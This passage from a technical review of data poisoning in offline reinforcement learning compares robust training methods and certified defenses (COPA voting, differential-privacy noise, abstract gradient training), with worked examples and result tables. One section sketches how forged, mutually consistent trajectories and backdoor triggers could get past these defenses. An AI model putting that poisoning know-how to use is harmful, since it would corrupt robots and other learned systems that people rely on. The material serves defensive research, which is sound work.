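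The same paper's optimizer first moves the parameters of one value network in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original parameters. This raised IQL's average score from 34 to 44 under random corruption and from 22 to 36 under adversarial corruption. Robust IQL improved less, from 34 to 39 under random corruption and from 38 to 40 under adversarial corruption. Each result averages only three training runs, and the size of the first step differed by robot and type of corruption.

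*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tests a newer offline RL method on two tasks from the OGBench benchmark, in which a robot arm moves a cube and a four-legged robot crosses a large maze. Random actions replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the logged actions. The new method had the highest success rate at every level on the cube task. In the maze, ReBRAC, an established method, did better at milder corruption, but the new method did better at 40%. The paper describes the random actions as a change to the data collection, so the log probably shows their real consequences. If so, the experiment tested tolerance of poor behavior rather than of false records, which are harder for offline RL to handle.

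### Attacks that exploit the defenses

Even in the adversarial tests, the records to corrupt were chosen at random. Yang and colleagues also computed their changes to states, actions and next states from the value estimates of EDAC, a different algorithm, so the attack wasn't tailored to the learner or its defenses. Such changes can do less harm than random noise. In the ADG experiments, IQL without repair scored 32 with adversarial changes to the states and 25 with random ones. A good score under "adversarial corruption" therefore doesn't show how a method would perform in the worst case.

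An attacker who knew the defenses could make the false records consistent with one another. In the previous section's example, 100 honest runs turn right at the junction, and an attacker adds two runs that turn left to the loading dock, with a false reward of 1 at each of ten steps. The log contains no honest left turns, so Robust IQL's Huber loss has no correct targets for that turn to outweigh the false ones. All the value networks train on the same false records, so their estimates may well agree. Without discounting, the left turn appears to be worth 10 and the right turn 1.

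IQL weights each logged action in proportion to e^(βQ), and Yang and colleagues set β to 3. One left turn therefore counts about 500 billion (e^27) times as much as one right turn. Even if the code capped every weight at 100, the two left turns would together outweigh the hundred right turns, which would each have a weight of at most 1.

The other methods have similar gaps. A Decision Transformer conditioned on the highest return in the log could follow the two forged runs, because they are logged with a return of 10. ADG could miss these runs because it detects noise, and the states recorded on a real drive to the dock contain none.

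The main experiments also do not test backdoors. Like IQL, Robust IQL gives extra weight to highly rewarded actions, so it may be vulnerable to the backdoor attack by Gong and colleagues. Practice wouldn't expose the backdoor unless the trigger happened to appear.

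## Certificates: how many poisoned trajectories a policy provably withstands

The defenses in the previous section did well against randomly placed corruption, but no experiment can rule out a better attack. A certificate, by contrast, is a computed guarantee that no poisoning up to a stated size can change an action or lower the return below a stated level. Certified sizes for offline RL range from one or two trajectories to a tenth or more of a small log, and certification usually lowers a policy's normal performance somewhat.

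### One vote per partition

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, computed the first practical certificates for offline RL against arbitrary changes to whole trajectories. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a number, called a hash, from the contents of each trajectory, and use it to assign the trajectory to one of several partitions. For Atari games, the hash is the sum of all the pixel values.
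2. Train a separate policy on each partition.
3. At every state, let the policies vote and take the most popular action.

A trajectory's hash doesn't depend on the rest of the log, so adding or deleting one trajectory changes only one partition and at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one leaves its partition and the new one may land in another. Median-of-means works similarly, because a bad record can spoil only its own batch.

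Suppose 50 policies vote 38 to 12 for turning right at the junction. If an attacker switches 12 votes, right still leads 26 to 24. One more switch ties the vote at 25 to 25. The action is therefore safe up to a poisoning size of 12, or 13 if ties go to the right turn. A size of 12 means 12 added trajectories or six replaced ones.

The count holds for any learner that always produces the same policy from the same partition, because it is calculated as if one bad trajectory could take over a policy completely. That is too pessimistic for learners that are harder to corrupt. If the delivery robot's log, with its 90 right turns and 10 left turns, is split into ten partitions and all ten policies turn right, the certificate covers at most five added runs. A single clone that trains on the whole log and takes the most frequent action would withstand 80 added left turns if ties go to the right turn.

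Even a unanimous vote among 50 policies certifies robustness to at most 25 poisoned trajectories, however large the log is. More partitions raise that limit but leave each policy with less data, which matters most at rare states. If ten of the robot's 100 runs pass the fire door, about a third of ten partitions will contain none of them. The policies trained on those partitions have no examples of what to do at the door, so the vote margin may be small there, and an attacker would likely target that state.

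### Voting over recent steps

Wu and colleagues call such weak points bottleneck states. They address them by adding up the votes from the last few steps as well as the current one. In their example, six policies split 3 to 3 at the current state, so one poisoned trajectory could decide the action. Over the last seven steps, the policies cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other. The certificate rises from 0 to 2, because the first action would still win 22 to 20 if two policies switched all their votes.

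Another version picks whichever window has the largest average margin. In the same example, it certifies robustness to only 1 poisoned trajectory, because an attacker can also influence the choice of window.

Both versions assume that the right action seldom changes from one step to the next. In the delivery robot's corridor, every policy might vote "forward" for three steps and then "right" at the junction. Over a four-step window, "forward" would get three times as many votes as "right", and the robot would miss its turn.

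Wu and colleagues tested all three rules on two Atari games and a driving simulator, Highway. The Atari games are Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road mostly by moving forward, and Breakout, where the player has to keep moving a paddle to meet a ball. The learner is DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates action values with a neural network. Each cell below gives the return without poisoning, then the average certified size over the steps of a run.

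| Environment | Ordinary training | 50 policies, current step | 50 policies, last four steps | 50 policies, flexible window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0; 16.8 | 11.7; 17.2 | 11.9; 16.9 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3; 2.1 | 15.0; 1.9 | 45.0; 1.6 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1; 7.2 | 13.4; 6.3 | 22.5; 6.3 |

The longer window helped slightly in Freeway. In the other two environments, it cut the return by more than half compared with voting on the current step, without enlarging the certificate. The loss of return from partitioning itself is hard to judge in Breakout, where the return from ordinary training had a standard deviation of 117.

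### Searching for the lowest possible return

A certificate for single actions doesn't bound how far an attacker could reduce the return. Wu and colleagues get that bound by searching a tree of possible runs. Starting from the first state, the search follows every action that an attacker with a given budget could make the vote select, and repeats this at each state it reaches. The lowest return of any branch is the certified lower bound.

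The search stays manageable only if it can exclude actions. Suppose 20 policies vote on three actions at a state, the actions get 10, 9 and 1 votes, and the attacker can switch five votes. The third action can reach 6 votes at most, which leaves 14 for the other two. One of those must have at least 7, so the third action cannot win and the search can exclude it at that state.

Even so, two actions at each step produce about a million branches after 20 steps and up to 4 × 10²² after 75. Wu and colleagues therefore limited the search to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout, but covered Highway's full 30 steps. Within those limits, the unpoisoned policies earned only 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout. The method also requires discrete actions and a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They suggest that repeated sampling could extend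 the method to random environments, but the guarantee would then hold only with high probability.

### Limiting influence with noise

Liu, Cullen and colleagues avoid the tree search by borrowing from differential privacy, a set of methods that hide whether any one person's record was in a dataset. If nobody can tell from a trained policy whether a record was present, that record can't have changed the policy much.

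Each training step draws a random part of the log, clips the gradients by shortening any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to the update. Clipping each transition's gradient protects against edited transitions, and clipping each trajectory's combined contribution protects against forged trajectories. Even a false reward of a million can't contribute more to the update than the limit allows, and the noise obscures most of that contribution.

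The resulting guarantee applies to any two logs that differ in at most r records. For any set of possible policies, the probability that training on one log produces a policy in that set is at most e^ε times the probability for the other log, plus δ. Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the contamination rate. Both ε and δ grow with r.

Let J be the expected return after training on the clean log and b the highest possible return, with no return below zero. After training on a log with up to r changes, the expected return is at least

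e^(−ε)(J − bδ).

For the delivery robot, b is 1. If J is 0.9 and δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.54 at ε = 0.5 and 0.33 at ε = 1. The results below use a related privacy measure, Rényi differential privacy, which gave better certificates in every test.

The same reasoning gives a guarantee for single actions when the action space is discrete. Suppose 90% of noisy training runs would choose "right" at the junction and 10% would choose "left". Ignoring δ, poisoning can at most lower the share for "right" to 0.9e^(−ε) and raise the share for "left" to 0.1e^ε. "Right" remains the more common choice as long as ε is below about 1.1.

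These guarantees are statistical, unlike COPA's count. Liu and colleagues train 50 noisy policies and use them to estimate the shares and the return, with a stated confidence of 99.9%. For J, they run each policy ten times and subtract about 9% of the highest possible return to allow for sampling error. The formula assumes 500 independent runs, but each group of ten shares a policy, so the real confidence may be lower. The return bound also describes an average over noisy training runs, so a single policy could do worse.

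### What certification costs in clean performance

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for DQN, including their rerun of COPA with 50 partitions. The certified sizes are for poisoning of whole trajectories and are again averaged over the steps of a run. The Freeway log has 976 trajectories and the Breakout log has 3,648.

| Game | Method | Clean return | Return lost | Average certified size | Share of the log |
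|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | | | |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 16% | 32.6 | 3.3% |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 17% | 58.7 | 6.0% |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 20% | 102.4 | 10.5% |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 18% | 10.1 | 1.0% |
| Breakout | No noise | 385 | | | |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 367 | 5% | 3.2 | 0.09% |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 321 | 17% | 7.6 | 0.21% |
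| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268 | 30% | 16.9 | 0.46% |
| COPA in Breakout | 50 partitions | 326 | 15% | 6.6 | 0.18% |

In Freeway, the first addition of noise causes most of the loss in return, and tripling the noise then triples the certificate with little further loss. Noise reduces the return more in Breakout, where noise level 2 cut it by 74% with C51, another value-learning algorithm.

Liu and colleagues report certificates about five times as large as COPA's when comparing the most robust state in each run. On average, at a similar clean return, their certificates are about six times as large in Freeway but only 15% larger in Breakout. Their rerun of COPA also gave different results from the original, which averaged 16.8 in Freeway and 2.1 in Breakout, so the advantage depends partly on the log and the training setup.

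Certificates vary widely between states. In Breakout at noise level 1.5, the average certificate covers 7.6 trajectories and the largest covers 99. Liu and colleagues suggest that the large ones occur at critical moments, when one action is clearly best. Wu and colleagues argue the reverse, that policies tend to disagree at the states where a mistake does the most harm. The disagreement matters because an attacker needs only one critical state with a small certificate, but the published averages don't show which view is right.

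For the half-cheetah, which has continuous actions, Liu and colleagues certify only the return. Noise levels of 1, 2 and 3 lowered the clean return from 96 to 91, 87 and 83. At level 2, the certified return is 49 if up to 200 of the 2,000 trajectories are poisoned and 23 if up to 400 are. When they attacked this policy by reversing the rewards in 200 and 400 trajectories, it still earned 68 and 61. The worst possible return with 400 poisoned trajectories is therefore between 23 and 61.

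### Where the 7.17% and 0.008% come from

Liu and colleagues claim they can certify that a policy in Freeway loses less than half its return with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, about 900 times the 0.008% for COPA.

The first figure corresponds to 70 of the 976 trajectories in their log. The second must refer to a different log, because 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of a trajectory. The original COPA experiments used 121,892 Freeway trajectories, and 0.008% of those is about 10. If that is the source, the two methods certify 70 and 10 trajectories, a ratio of 7, and the rest of the gap comes from dividing by logs of very different sizes. The Breakout figures, 2.05% and 0.0075%, similarly correspond to about 75 and 16 trajectories.

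The percentages also describe different guarantees. The 7.17% applies to the expected return over full episodes, averaged over training noise and any randomness in the game. COPA's figure holds with certainty, but only for one deterministic run of at most 400 steps, in which the unpoisoned policy earns about 4 points.

A percentage is a poor way to report COPA's certificates. COPA can certify at most half as many poisoned trajectories as there are partitions, so for a fixed number of partitions, a log ten times as large has a percentage limit one tenth as high, even though an attacker must forge just as many trajectories.

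### When the log may already be poisoned

Both methods define their guarantees from a clean log, but engineers who need a certificate often have a log they don't trust. COPA's count still works for them, because the distance between two logs is the same in both directions. If the vote on the untrusted log certifies a size of 12, every log within that distance gives the same action. If the poison's size is at most 12, the clean log is one of these, so the poison didn't change the action.

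Engineers can't confirm that condition from the certificate. Suppose the clean vote would have been 38 to 12 for turning right, but an attacker added 20 trajectories that switched 20 votes. The engineers now see 32 votes for left and 18 for right, and the method certifies the wrong turn up to a size of at least 6. They need outside reason to believe the log contains no more poisoned trajectories than the certified size, such as a limit on how many each contributor could submit.

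A certified action may also be wrong even without poisoning, because certificates compare a policy with the one that clean data would have produced, and the clean-data policy may itself be bad. Certificates therefore don't conflict with the worst-case lower bounds on offline RL, which measure loss against the best policy.

The return bound is less useful when the log is suspect. Estimating J takes hundreds of test runs, and engineers who can do them safely will already have measured how the policy performs under ordinary conditions. The bound is more informative for a team that trusts its log and is deciding how many outside trajectories to accept.

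### Whether a certificate covers a trigger

A certificate for one state does not cover the same state with an orange sticker in view. But COPA's theorem applies to any input, so the robot could count the votes at every state it reaches and stop when the margin is too small. If the poisoning stays within the certified size, this check works even for a trigger nobody anticipated.

A majority vote among policies trained on separate parts of the data would in principle stop the backdoor that disabled a robot arm with only three poisoned episodes, since three added episodes can change at most three votes. In practice, splitting that arm's 320 clean episodes among 50 policies would leave about six for each, and continuous movements don't allow a simple majority vote. The certificate would also guarantee only that the arm responds to the trigger as it would have without poisoning, and the unfamiliar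 trigger word made even the unpoisoned arm fail more often.

The return bounds assume an ordinary test environment. To cover a known trigger, engineers would have to measure J with the trigger present. *CertVLA* (2026) certifies vision-language-action policies against physical changes made after training to what the camera sees, which is a separate problem from a poisoned log.

### Later certificates and imitation learning

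*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies an ordinary training run without partitions or added noise. The method calculates a range for each network parameter that contains its value after training on any permitted version of the data. At each update, it bounds the gradient of every record, treats the n most harmful records as poisoned, and adjusts the ranges to match. If every set of parameters within the final ranges gives the same output, no permitted poisoning can change that output. For a backdoor, the check must also cover every permitted change to the input.

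The fast version usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but its ranges can be far too wide because it lets the attacker pick a different worst set of records for each parameter. In a test with 128 records, ten parameters and one false label, the total width of the ranges was 340 after about two seconds of computation. An exact optimization reduced it to 15 but took 54 minutes.

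On handwritten digits with false labels, partition voting gave stronger guarantees throughout, though it required 3,000 models and about 20 hours instead of a few seconds. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, n limits the poisoned records in each training batch, not in the whole dataset, so a certificate for n = 10 is not comparable with a COPA certificate for ten trajectories. The method can, however, cover slight errors in every record, which would use up any budget that counts altered trajectories.

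*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) certifies a selection of data instead of a policy. Its method selects trajectories from a pool of safe and unsafe ones, then uses a separate calibration set to test whether the selection is safe enough. On a half-cheetah task, it issued a certificate in 5% of trials with 50 calibration trajectories and in 38% with 400.

Among these methods, the one Sosnin and colleagues tested on a driving log comes closest to a certificate for imitation learning. Their network predicts a steering angle from a camera image. They trained it on five videos, then fine-tuned its last layers on a sixth with difficult lighting. An attacker could shift some of the sixth video's recorded angles by a limited amount. The certified limit on the average squared error rose with the number of false angles and depended strongly on how far the attacker could shift each one.

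That limit applies to images from the recorded drive, not to those the car would see once its own steering errors compound. Partition voting would certify a cloned policy's discrete actions at any state it reaches, because the vote count doesn't depend on how the policies are trained. Bounding the policy's return would still require the tree search or a replacement.
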